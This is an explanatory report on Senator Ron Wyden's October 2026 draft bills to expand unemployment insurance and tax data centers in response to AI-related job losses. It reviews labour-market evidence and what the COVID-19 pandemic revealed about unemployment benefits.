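# Senator Ron Wyden's October 2026 proposals to expand unemployment insurance against AI job losses

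## Unemployment insurance in the United States and the drafts of October 23, 2026

On October 23, 2026, Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Finance Committee, released two draft bills meant to prepare the country for job losses from artificial intelligence. The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (the workers bill) would expand unemployment insurance, the joint federal and state program that temporarily pays part of the lost wages of workers who lose a job through no fault of their own. It would also support workers displaced by AI while they train for other work. The data center tax draft would put an excise tax on companies that operate data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs, and withdraw some of their tax breaks. Wyden presents the tax as a way to fund help for workers, but Congress could pass either bill without the other.

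### The package and its status

Three other Democrats co-sponsor the workers bill, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026): Chuck Schumer of New York, who leads the party in the Senate, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. Three organizations endorse it: the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for low-paid and unemployed workers; the Economic Security Project, which promotes cash support for households; and Employ America, a think tank that argues for full employment. The release names no co-sponsor or endorser for the data center tax draft. It appeared in the section of the committee's website for the ranking member, who leads the minority party's members, so it gives the position of Wyden and his allies rather than that of the committee's Republican majority.

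Press accounts differ on whether the proposals have been introduced. According to the page description of CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), Wyden was introducing a bill that Friday. Blake (2026), in the Newsweek article *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, also began by reporting that Democrats were introducing legislation, but near the end called the proposals "currently draft legislation". The proposals are still drafts, and Wyden's release uses that word for both texts. A senator introduces a bill by filing it with the Senate, which gives it a number and refers it to a committee. The text Wyden released of the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) is laid out as a U.S. Senate bill, but the spaces for the number and the committee are blank. The confusion is understandable because the same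 page includes the words "introduced the following bill; which was read twice and referred", stock wording that the Senate's drafting office puts at the head of a bill before anyone files it. Until Wyden files the two texts, he can change any figure in either one without a vote.

| Text | Part | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Workers bill | Title I | Set national minimum standards for regular state benefits and widen eligibility |
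| Workers bill | Title II | Pay benefits for longer when unemployment is high, with full federal funding |
| Workers bill | Title III | Create Transition Wages, income support for workers displaced by AI who retrain, and a pilot program of scholarships |
| Workers bill | Title IV | Create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside unemployment insurance, such as gig workers |
| Workers bill | Title V | Change how unemployment benefits count toward the earned income credit, a tax credit for low-paid workers |
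| Data center tax draft | New tax | Put an excise tax on data center operators |
| Data center tax draft | Tax breaks | Deny data centers bonus depreciation, opportunity zone benefits and research credits, among others |

Bonus depreciation, in the last row, lets businesses deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year they start using it, rather than over several years as under the ordinary rules. Opportunity zones are mostly poor districts where investors get relief from capital gains tax.

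Little in the workers bill is specific to AI, although Wyden presents it as an answer to AI. Title I has 19 sections and Title II has ten, and both deal with the ordinary unemployment system, which treats job losses from automation, a recession or poor management alike. Transition Wages and the scholarship pilot take up two sections. The balance reflects the bill's origin in Wyden's Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of July 2025 (the 2025 bill), which a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025) describes as preparation for the next recession. The 2025 bill already included extra weeks of benefits that start automatically when unemployment rises, requirements for adequate state benefits and a jobseeker's allowance. In the October release, Wyden still speaks of repairing a system that is "brittle and out of date" before the next crisis, and he presents AI as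 the likely cause of that crisis.

An August white paper on the website of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) had already proposed the same two tax changes, ending existing investment incentives for data centers and creating a new excise tax to bring in steady revenue. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* reported that Wyden asked for comments by August 31, above all on how to spend the excise tax revenue. He thought people harmed by AI should come first. He expected to publish a discussion draft in the fall, and the October text is that draft.

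### Who qualifies for benefits now

Congress created unemployment insurance in the Social Security Act of 1935. The federal government sets broad requirements, and each state writes its own rules within them. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2025) counts 53 programs, including those of the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The system is meant to replace part of the income of people who lose their jobs and, by doing so, to support spending in a recession. Franklin Roosevelt had the second purpose in mind when he signed the act and called it "a structure intended to lessen the force of possible future depressions".

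To draw benefits, a person must have earned a certain amount, or worked for a certain time, in a covered job. Covered jobs are those on which employers pay unemployment payroll taxes, plus most jobs in state and local government. The person must also have lost the job through no fault of their own, and must be able to work, available for work and actively looking for it. A layoff for lack of work meets the no-fault condition, but quitting usually does so only if the state accepts the reason as good cause, and which reasons count varies by state.

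States measure past work over a 12-month window called the base period. In almost every state, this is the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters before the claim, which leaves out the most recent work. For someone who files in mid-November 2026, the last five completed quarters end in September, so the base period runs from July 2025 through June 2026. If this person started a first job in February 2026, the state counts only the pay from February through June. If the job started in July, the state counts no earnings, and the person gets no benefit despite four months of steady work. Federal law lets states use broader definitions that soften this result, but the Congressional Research Service still describes the standard 12-month window as the usual one.

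The rules suit people who have worked steadily as employees. The largest group they generally leave out is self-employed workers, who can include independent contractors and gig workers. People looking for a first job also have no employment record to count. Title IV of the workers bill is for people in this position.

### How much the benefit pays, and for how long

Most states aim to replace half of a worker's average weekly wage over the base period, up to a weekly maximum. If *W* is the former weekly wage and *M* the state's maximum, the weekly benefit *B* is

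*B* = the smaller of *W* / 2 and *M*.

The replacement rate is the benefit as a share of the former wage, *B* / *W*. It stays at one half until half the wage reaches the maximum benefit, then falls as the former wage rises. Some states add an allowance for dependents. Over the 12 months to December 2024, the national average benefit was about $454 a week, a little under $2,000 a month.

Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, but a worker can qualify for fewer. A state can give every eligible worker the same number of weeks, or it can tie the number to past earnings. For example, it may use past earnings to set the total amount a worker can draw. A worker with a total of $4,000 and a weekly benefit of $250 would then run out after 16 weeks, even if the state's maximum is 26. Many states also pay nothing for the first week of a claim, known as the waiting week.

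When unemployment in a state is high enough, a program Congress created in 1970 provides extended benefits for another 13 or 20 weeks, depending on the state's law and economy. The weekly amount still follows the state's rules, so a state with low regular benefits also has low extended benefits. Congress has often added temporary programs during recessions. The last of these, from the COVID-19 pandemic, ended in September 2021, so a worker who loses a job to AI today has only the permanent system.

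### Who pays for it

States fund regular benefits through payroll taxes on employers. Each state decides how much of a worker's pay to tax and at what rates, and it charges more to employers whose former workers have drawn more in benefits (experience rating). The money goes into the state's account in the federal Unemployment Trust Fund at the US Treasury, and the state can generally withdraw it only to pay benefits. The account is supposed to grow in good years and shrink in bad ones. If it runs out of money, the state borrows from the federal government to keep paying benefits and repays the loan under terms set by federal law. The US Department of Labor pays the states' administrative costs.

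Under experience rating, an employer who replaces staff with software will in principle pay higher state taxes, but the amounts can be small. Federal law requires each state's top tax rate to be at least 5.4 percent, and a state can tax as little as the first $7,000 of a worker's yearly pay without cost to its employers. In a state that used both minimums, an employer would owe at most $378 a year for each worker still on the payroll, which is not much of a deterrent compared with the salary saved. Many states tax more pay or have higher top rates.

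The figure of 5.4 percent comes from the device that holds the whole system together. Beside the state taxes there is a federal one, under the Federal Unemployment Tax Act. Section 3301 of the Internal Revenue Code sets it at 6 percent, and section 3306 applies it to the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay. Section 3302 then gives back up to 5.4 percentage points of it as a credit, provided that the Secretary of Labor has approved the state's unemployment law. For one worker who earns at least $7,000 a year, the employer's bill comes out like this:

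| | With an approved state law | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax, 6% of $7,000 | $420 | $420 |
| Credit, 5.4% of $7,000 | $378 | $0 |
| Employer owes | $42 | $420 |

Employers can claim the full 5.4-point credit even if they pay their state a lower rate, because section 3302 treats them as though they had paid the state's top rate, up to 5.4 percent. A firm with few layoffs, for example, may pay only 1 percent. This rule gives states a reason to set their top rate at 5.4 percent or higher. If a state's top rate were only 4 percent, its employers would lose part of the credit.

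Congress can thus give states a strong reason to comply without ordering them to do anything. Section 3304(a) of the code lists what a state's law must contain for the Secretary to approve it. If a state refused one of the conditions, its employers' federal tax would rise tenfold. In a state with a million workers who each earn at least $7,000, employers would pay an extra $378 million a year, none of which would go into the state's own trust fund. The state would also lose its federal money for administration. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1937 in *Steward Machine Company v. Davis*, reasoning that tempting states with a tax credit does not amount to coercion.

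The penalty for unpaid federal loans is milder. If a state has a loan outstanding on January 1 of two consecutive years and does not repay it by November 10 of the second year, its employers lose 0.3 percentage points of the credit, or $21 per worker, and lose more each year the debt remains.

The workers bill relies on this lever. The opening sections of the U.S. Senate draft add paragraphs to the list in section 3304(a), including minimums for the weekly benefit and the number of weeks it is paid. States would still run their programs and collect their taxes, but they would have less freedom to set benefits. Regular benefits come from state accounts, so higher federal minimums would mean higher state taxes on employers or smaller trust fund balances, unless Congress also provided money.

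### How far apart the states are

Federal conditions currently leave the size of the benefit almost entirely to the states, so workers who lose the same job can receive several times as much in one state as in another. According to the Congressional Research Service, the maximum weekly benefit in July 2024 ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $1,033 in Massachusetts. The next table applies the usual half-of-wages formula to both states and excludes dependents' allowances.

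| Former weekly wage | Benefit in Mississippi | Replacement rate | Benefit in Massachusetts | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $200 | 50% | $200 | 50% |
| $1,000 | $235 | 24% | $500 | 50% |
| $2,000 | $235 | 12% | $1,000 | 50% |

The lowest-paid worker in the table would get the same benefit in either state. The two programs differ in their ceilings on benefits. Mississippi's ceiling takes effect above a wage of $470 a week, or $11.75 an hour for a 40-hour week, so it reduces benefits for many people who are not well paid. In Massachusetts, the ceiling takes effect only above $2,066 a week.

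High earners lose the most under a low benefit ceiling. The job cuts linked to AI have so far been largely in technology, as Blake noted, and technology jobs tend to pay well. A software developer who had earned $2,000 a week would collect $6,110 over 26 weeks without work in Mississippi and $26,000 in Massachusetts.

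## How many jobs AI has cost by late 2026

No one has a reliable count of the jobs AI has cost the United States. Employers gave AI as the reason for about 142,000 of the job cuts they announced from January through November 2026. Researchers who looked for jobs that employers never created found a shortfall of about 1.5 million white-collar jobs, but they could not tell how much of it AI caused. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, low by historical standards. These figures can all be right because they measure different things. The distinction matters for Wyden's package because unemployment insurance helps with only some kinds of job loss.

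### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives the firm's totals for all causes, and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives those for AI.

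| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Total job cuts were 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025, while those attributed to AI were 160 percent higher. Challenger has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023, and two-thirds of the cuts it has recorded for that reason came in 2026.

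The cuts have also spread beyond the technology industry, though Blake still found most of them there in October. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, on the employers citing AI in November: "These are consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies." Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, their highest monthly total on record.

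Challenger counts planned job cuts, so its figures are a poor measure of how many people are out of work. In November, Procter & Gamble announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, a reduction that CFi.CN links to automation. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. One company's plan for the next four years therefore probably accounts for much of the November AI figure. Some of those jobs may disappear as people retire, without anyone filing for unemployment benefits. The October figure for AI was at most about 1,300, less than a sixteenth of November's, so a few large announcements can greatly change the monthly figure.

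Nobody checks the reasons employers give for job cuts. A company may cite automation to investors when the cause is weak sales, or avoid telling its staff that it is automating. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and Lightcast, a labor market data company: an employer that cites AI should name the work that AI changes.

The count can also be too low. It averages about 63,000 cuts a month in 2026 across all causes, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month in 2025. Most layoffs never reach the news, and some of those may involve AI. Employers attribute about 13,000 cuts a month to AI, less than 1 percent of the bureau's figure.

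### Why unemployment can stay low

The unemployment rate fell from 4.1 percent in October to 4.0 percent in November, so AI had probably not yet put millions of people out of work. But employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also reported that revisions took 78,000 jobs off the totals for September and October.

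The unemployment rate fell because the labor force shrank (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The labor force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, lost about 178,000 people in November and 1 million over the year. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job, and the government generally counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. If 41 people in a labor force of 1,000 are unemployed and one of them stops looking, the rate drops from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, although nobody has found a job.

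That does not show that people left because of AI. Net immigration has nearly stopped, so the country needs fewer new jobs. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, noted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics went further and called the jobs report "awesomely strong". He thinks employers cannot add many jobs because most people who want one already have one.

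The low unemployment rate is good evidence against mass unemployment from AI, but weak evidence about subtler effects. A graduate who cannot find office work does not count as unemployed after taking a job in a café, or after leaving the labor force to go back to school.

### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026, estimates job losses from slower hiring. It was written by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that aims to help workers train for and move into new jobs. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, lead RAISE US. Two dozen large companies and philanthropies back it, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*.

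*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) extends the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present and compares it with the actual number of jobs. If the trend had continued, there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent.

Less than half of that gap is an actual decline. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 in the gap are jobs that would exist if growth had continued on its earlier trend. Employment also falls when employers leave vacancies unfilled, and the researchers trace the gap to people "not being hired in the first place" rather than to layoffs.

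The estimated gap depends heavily on how fast white-collar employment is assumed to have grown otherwise. Lowering that assumed growth by half a percentage point a year since the end of 2019 eliminates about 1.1 million of the 1.5 million missing jobs. A similar calculation misled people earlier in the decade, when US payrolls were more than five million jobs below their pre-pandemic trend and the usual explanation was a shortage of workers. Hobijn and Sahin argued in *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* that this was a misreading of the data, partly because the number of missing jobs was inflated.

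Even a correct path would not establish the cause. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, when many companies hired more people than they turned out to need. According to Encoura, LinkedIn also ties slow hiring more to economic uncertainty and monetary policy than to AI, but without conclusive evidence.

The timing supports these doubts. Employment in the main white-collar industries, such as finance and professional services, peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so something else must have started the decline. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March 2022. AI may still have prolonged the decline or made it worse. By February 2026 these industries employed 1.9 percent fewer people than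 at the peak but were producing more. This could be because software was taking over some of the work or because companies were cutting staff they had never needed.

Job advertisements give somewhat better evidence, because they allow a comparison between industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026. Across the broader economy, it barely changed. A general slowdown would not easily explain the difference. But the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. If industries that use a lot of AI hired unusually many beginners then, part of the drop is a return to normal.

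### Comparing workers by their exposure to AI

Another approach is to compare workers in occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Researchers usually score an occupation's exposure by how many of its tasks a language model could do or greatly speed up. If AI is reducing employment, more exposed occupations should do worse than others in the same economy.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation from late 2022 to the summer of 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The comparison controls for shocks to each employer as a whole, so the result can't be explained by companies cutting back everywhere because borrowing had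 become expensive. It cannot rule out every other explanation, such as companies deciding to stop hiring junior programmers in particular after the pandemic boom.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that compares college majors by their exposure to AI, provides similar evidence on new graduates. Among those from the most exposed majors, employment was initially down 5 percentage points and earnings were down 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of the adjustment was in employment and little was in pay. The results probably differ because pay within an occupation can hold steady while people who can't get into it earn less elsewhere.

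*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), from the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, found little effect. It used the government's monthly household survey to track the shares of workers in occupations with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Those shares had hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations had not grown.

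The two 2025 studies conflict less than they seem to, because Gimbel and colleagues looked at the whole workforce. If people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations make up 2 percent of all workers, a 13 percent fall in their employment would remove about 0.26 percent of all jobs, which is easy to miss in a survey of some 60,000 households. A payroll company's records cover millions of workers and can show small groups clearly, but they leave out people whose employers are not its clients and people who have no employer. Together, the studies make a loss of jobs among young people starting out in exposed occupations fairly likely, and a large loss across the workforce unlikely, as of mid-2025. Neither study covers the past year, so they cannot rule out a larger effect since then.

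### What the government does not measure

Better federal data could narrow the range. The household survey separates people who lost a job from those who quit or are looking for their first one, but it does not ask whether AI was the reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of hiring and layoffs covers industries, not occupations, so it cannot show whether insurers are dismissing claims clerks or sales agents. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, but that survey is separate from those that follow individual workers. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) maps these federal sources. Standard data can also miss the new jobs that a technology creates, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* describes. Bills before Congress would require employers to report more.

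The missing information matters little for ordinary unemployment insurance, which covers layoffs whatever their cause. But Transition Wages are for workers displaced by AI, and neither an employer's press release nor a departure from the employment trend can show that AI caused a particular person's job loss.

*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the total number of jobs lost to AI is not a reason to do nothing. This is reasonable for programs that pay out only when people lose work, because they will spend little on AI job losses if there are few. The argument is weaker for programs that must build training capacity in advance, because they cost money even if the losses never come.

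The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called protecting US workers an extremely or very important priority for the government's approach to AI, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Asked about the parties, 23 percent preferred the Democrats on AI, 21 percent preferred the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job.

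The concern extends beyond office workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that his main worry was the loss of jobs to AI, including his own. But respondents could call worker protection important without accepting any tradeoff. The question did not mention higher benefits or a tax on data centers, so the result shows that respondents want some response, but not that they support Wyden's.

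### Layoffs, slower hiring and lower pay

The evidence describes three different losses, and unemployment insurance as it stands is built for layoffs alone. Take an insurance company that brings in software to process claims:

| Loss | What happens | What unemployment insurance pays now |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff | The company dismisses an experienced claims clerk | Weekly benefits, if the clerk meets the state's conditions |
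| Slower hiring | The company stops replacing clerks who retire, and a new graduate finds no opening | Nothing, if the graduate has no recent covered earnings |
| Lower pay | The dismissed clerk finds full-time work at a lower wage | Nothing once the new job starts |

The losses can overlap, because people who have already been laid off take longer to find work when companies hire less. Unemployment insurance covers that extra time only until their benefits run out. The graduate has no claim to extend, and help for people in that position depends on the jobseeker's allowance in Title IV of the workers bill.

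Lower pay can be the most expensive loss. If the clerk earned $1,500 a week and now earns $1,000, the difference is $26,000 a year, and it may last for many years after the benefits end. National figures cannot show how common such pay cuts are. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year to November while prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average worker's pay bought less, but inflation alone could account for that.

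Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that the government should respond to the prospect of weak demand for workers by aiming above all for full employment, Irwin and Brown report. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services rather than rely on cash payments. Plentiful jobs would help both the graduate and the clerk, whereas a higher weekly benefit would help only the clerk, and only until the clerk found another job.

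## What the COVID-19 pandemic revealed about unemployment insurance

Mass job loss during the pandemic tested unemployment insurance more severely than anything since 1935. Weekly continued claims, which people file for each week they seek benefits, rose from 2 million in February 2020 to 30 million in May and June, according to Sullivan and Vavra (2022). Benefits then cost almost $120 billion a month. In the second quarter of 2020, they equaled 9 percent of employee compensation, about four times the previous record. Because the permanent system covered too few people and paid too little, Congress added temporary programs. Much of the workers bill draws on what those programs did well and badly.

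### The emergency programs of March 2020

The CARES Act, which became law on March 27, 2020, created three unemployment programs. The Congressional Research Service lists the total each had paid out.

| Program | Who could get it | What it paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation (the supplement) | Anyone drawing an unemployment benefit | $600 a week until July 25, 2020; $300 a week from December 27, 2020, to September 4, 2021 | $443.6 billion |
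| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | People outside the regular system, such as gig workers | A weekly benefit tied to past earnings, with a minimum | $131.8 billion |
| Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation | People who had used up their regular benefits | Extra weeks at the same weekly rate | $85.3 billion |

The supplement accounted for two-thirds of the money. It was added to regular benefits and to payments from the other two programs, so a ride-hailing driver could receive both Pandemic Unemployment Assistance and the $600.

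Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was the first national unemployment benefit for the self-employed outside local disasters. Applicants had to be out of work or working less for a reason connected with COVID-19, unable to telework, and without paid leave. The third program began with 13 extra weeks of benefits (Federal Reserve, 2021), which Congress later increased to 53.

These categories worked poorly for people who had both wages and self-employment income. For example, a musician who earned most of her living from concerts and a little from a part-time shop job qualified for regular benefits, so she could not get Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. Her regular benefit was based only on her shop wages. In December 2020 Congress added $100 a week for such people. Every state but Idaho and South Dakota agreed to pay it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022), but payments totaled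 just $78.9 million.

The $600 supplement also had a fixed end date, and Congress failed to agree on an extension before it expired in July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10 percent. Federal law then provided no supplement for five months. President Trump filled six weeks of the gap by executive action, with up to $44 billion from the federal disaster fund, and states had to set up another payment to deliver it. This lapse is the main practical argument for benefits that rise and fall automatically with the unemployment rate.

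### Why everyone got the same $600

Wyden, who negotiated the supplement for Senate Democrats, wanted benefits to match each worker's former wage. The Labor Department warned that many states would need months to reprogram their computers for that. Some state systems ran on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and New Jersey's governor asked for volunteers who knew it. Adding a fixed sum to every payment was easier, and the negotiators chose $600 because it roughly closed the gap between claimants' average benefit and their average wage.

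A flat supplement that is right on average is too large or too small for most individuals. If a state pays half the former weekly wage *W*, the benefit with the supplement is *W* / 2 + $600, which is more than *W* for anyone who earned less than $1,200 a week. The threshold is lower in states with a low maximum benefit. Mississippi paid at most $235 a week, so the total there could not exceed $835. The next table does not apply state maximums.

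| Former weekly wage | Regular benefit | With $600 | Replacement rate | With $300 | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $200 | $800 | 200% | $500 | 125% |
| $800 | $400 | $1,000 | 125% | $700 | 88% |
| $1,200 | $600 | $1,200 | 100% | $900 | 75% |

In *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020), Ganong, Noel and Vavra used earnings data and each state's rules to calculate the distribution of replacement rates. They found that 76 percent of eligible unemployed workers could collect more than their former wage, and that the median replacement rate was 145 percent. This may have discouraged work, and it was unfair to low-paid people who kept their jobs. For example, a hospital cleaner could take home less than a laid-off hotel cleaner.

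### Late payments

Under federal standards, states should make 87 percent of first payments within two or three weeks, depending on whether the state has a waiting week. Many states fell far short in the spring of 2020. The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that states took an average of 25 days after the CARES Act to begin paying the supplement, 38 days to begin Pandemic Unemployment Assistance and 50 days to begin the extra weeks of benefits. Those figures measure only the time to the first payment in each state, and many applicants waited much longer while staff worked through backlogs or checked claims that the computer had flagged.

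The new program for the self-employed created the most work for states. States normally check a claim against the wages that employers report every quarter, but self-employed people have no such record. States had to build a second application with its own rules, and many had to reject a person for regular benefits before considering them for the new program.

States also had too few people who could decide claims. Federal law generally requires them to use civil service staff for this work. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress temporarily waived the rule so that states could rehire former employees and bring in temporary workers. But a new hire still has to learn the state's eligibility rules before deciding a disputed claim.

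### Fraud and overpayment

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated in September 2023 that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent, of the unemployment benefits paid from April 2020 to May 2023. The estimate covers both regular benefits and the emergency programs.

In February 2023, the Labor Department's inspector general told Congress that at least $191 billion of about $888 billion in benefits could have been paid improperly. Improper payments are any that break the rules, including those to people who honestly misread a form or whom the state wrongly approved. The inspector general applied an estimated error rate to the whole sum, so the $191 billion is not a count of proven cases.

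Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was slow to set up and easy to defraud because self-employed applicants had no employer. In a regular claim, the former employer gets a notice and can object that the person never worked there or still does. For most of 2020, applicants to the pandemic program could also certify their own eligibility without documenting past work. The Labor Department later estimated that about 36 percent of the program's payments were improper.

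The flat supplement made each false claim more valuable. Anyone who used a stolen identity to qualify for even the smallest weekly benefit also received the extra $600 a week, which came to $10,200 over 17 weeks. States allowed applicants to claim for past weeks, so much of that money could arrive at once. Criminals could file under the same name in several states because states did not routinely compare their claims. In December 2020, after the most generous months had ended, Congress required proof of past work and limited backdating.

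The pandemic worsened a long-standing problem with improper payments. The Congressional Research Service reports that the estimated share of improper payments was above 10 percent in 14 of the past 18 years. Tighter checks can also harm honest claimants, because a system that holds every doubtful claim will delay or refuse some valid ones. In 2020 and 2021, states often delayed payments to people who qualified while quickly paying others who did not, which suggests that poor information was a bigger problem than lax checks.

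States later demanded repayment from honest claimants who had been overpaid because an official made a mistake or a rule changed after they applied. Often, these claimants had already spent the money on rent and food.

### Whether the benefits kept people from work

Critics had a plausible case that the supplement would discourage work, because most recipients got more in benefits than they had earned in wages. According to a Richmond Fed review, unemployed people may turn down suitable offers in the hope of better ones, and companies that expect to have to pay more may then create fewer vacancies. The effect could therefore reach beyond the people who draw benefits.

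The most detailed study of the supplement is *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, by Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2024). They used bank records covering millions of households, which show when benefits arrive, when pay from a new employer begins and how much people spend. They compared job-finding before and after the $600 ended in July 2020 and the $300 began in January 2021. They also used the fact that the supplement was a flat sum, which raised the income of low-paid workers by a much larger percentage than that of better-paid ones. If the money discouraged work, low-paid workers should have slowed their return to work the most.

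The supplement slowed the return to work only slightly. Greig and Sullivan, who co-wrote the study, describe it as financial relief "without being a significant drag on the economic recovery". Economists Petrosky-Nadeau and Valletta, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in 2021, estimated that of 28 unemployed people in a given month early that year, about seven would receive a job offer they would normally accept, and one of the seven would decline it because of the $300 supplement.

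Spending reacted much more strongly. Ganong and colleagues measured this by comparing people whose benefits arrived promptly with people who had also lost work but whose benefits were delayed by a backlog. Even after the supplement had left them with unusually high savings, households that normally have little in the bank kept spending a large part of each extra dollar. Ganong and colleagues conclude that temporary supplements are a promising way to support demand in a recession.

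### The states that stopped early

A second test came in 2021, when hiring had recovered and many employers complained they could not find staff. Twenty-six states announced they would end some or all of the federal benefits before September, though courts in Indiana and Maryland ordered those two states to keep paying them. The rest of the country kept the benefits, so economists could compare similar workers under different rules at the same time.

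Coombs, Dube and colleagues did this in *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (2021), with bank data on people who were receiving benefits in the spring. They compared those in states that withdrew in June with people who had been unemployed for as long in states that did not. By the first week of August, the withdrawal had produced these differences:

| Outcome | Effect of ending benefits early |
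|---|---|
| Share of people receiving benefits | Down 35 percentage points |
| Share with a job | Up 4.4 percentage points |
| Average benefits | Down $278 a week |
| Average earnings | Up $14 a week |
| Average spending | Down $145 a week |

About one more person found work for every eight who lost benefits. Higher earnings made up only 5 percent of the lost income, and people cut their spending by about half of what they lost. GOBankingRates' *States That Ended Unemployment Benefits Early Saw a $2 Billion Drop* reports the study's finding that household spending fell by a total of nearly $2 billion in the states that withdrew.

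*Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?* (Holzer, Hubbard and Strain, 2021) found a larger effect on work. It used the government's monthly household survey and concluded that, among people aged 25 to 54, the rate at which the unemployed moved into jobs rose by about two-thirds after states ended the benefits early. The results may differ partly because the studies followed different people. Coombs and colleagues studied people who had already been on benefits for some time, who usually find work more slowly, whereas the survey includes the recently unemployed. The survey also contains few unemployed people in any one state, which makes its estimates less precise.

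Even the larger estimate implies a modest effect on national unemployment. Holzer and colleagues calculated that the unemployment rate would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower that July and August if every state had stopped the benefits in June. The rate in July was 5.4 percent. The benefits did keep some people from taking jobs, as the objection says, but they explain little of that year's unemployment. Equitable Growth's *Early evidence on federal government income supports* (2022) also describes a limited effect on the return to work.

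These results support emergency supplements better than they support permanently higher benefits. In 2020 many businesses were closed. Stay-at-home orders also reduced demand, as the Congressional Research Service's *How Did COVID-19 Unemployment Insurance Benefits Impact Consumer Spending and Employment?* (2022) explains, so there was often no job to find, however hard a person searched. Many of the unemployed were waiting for a former employer to call them back. Workers also knew that the extra money was temporary, and few would give up a lasting job for a few more weeks of it. A worker displaced by AI has no employer to go back to, and with unemployment at 4 percent there are other jobs to find. A permanent increase would let that worker afford a longer search, which could lead to more weeks on benefits or to a better-fitting job. The pandemic studies do not show which effect would be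 larger.

### How the lessons entered Wyden's bills

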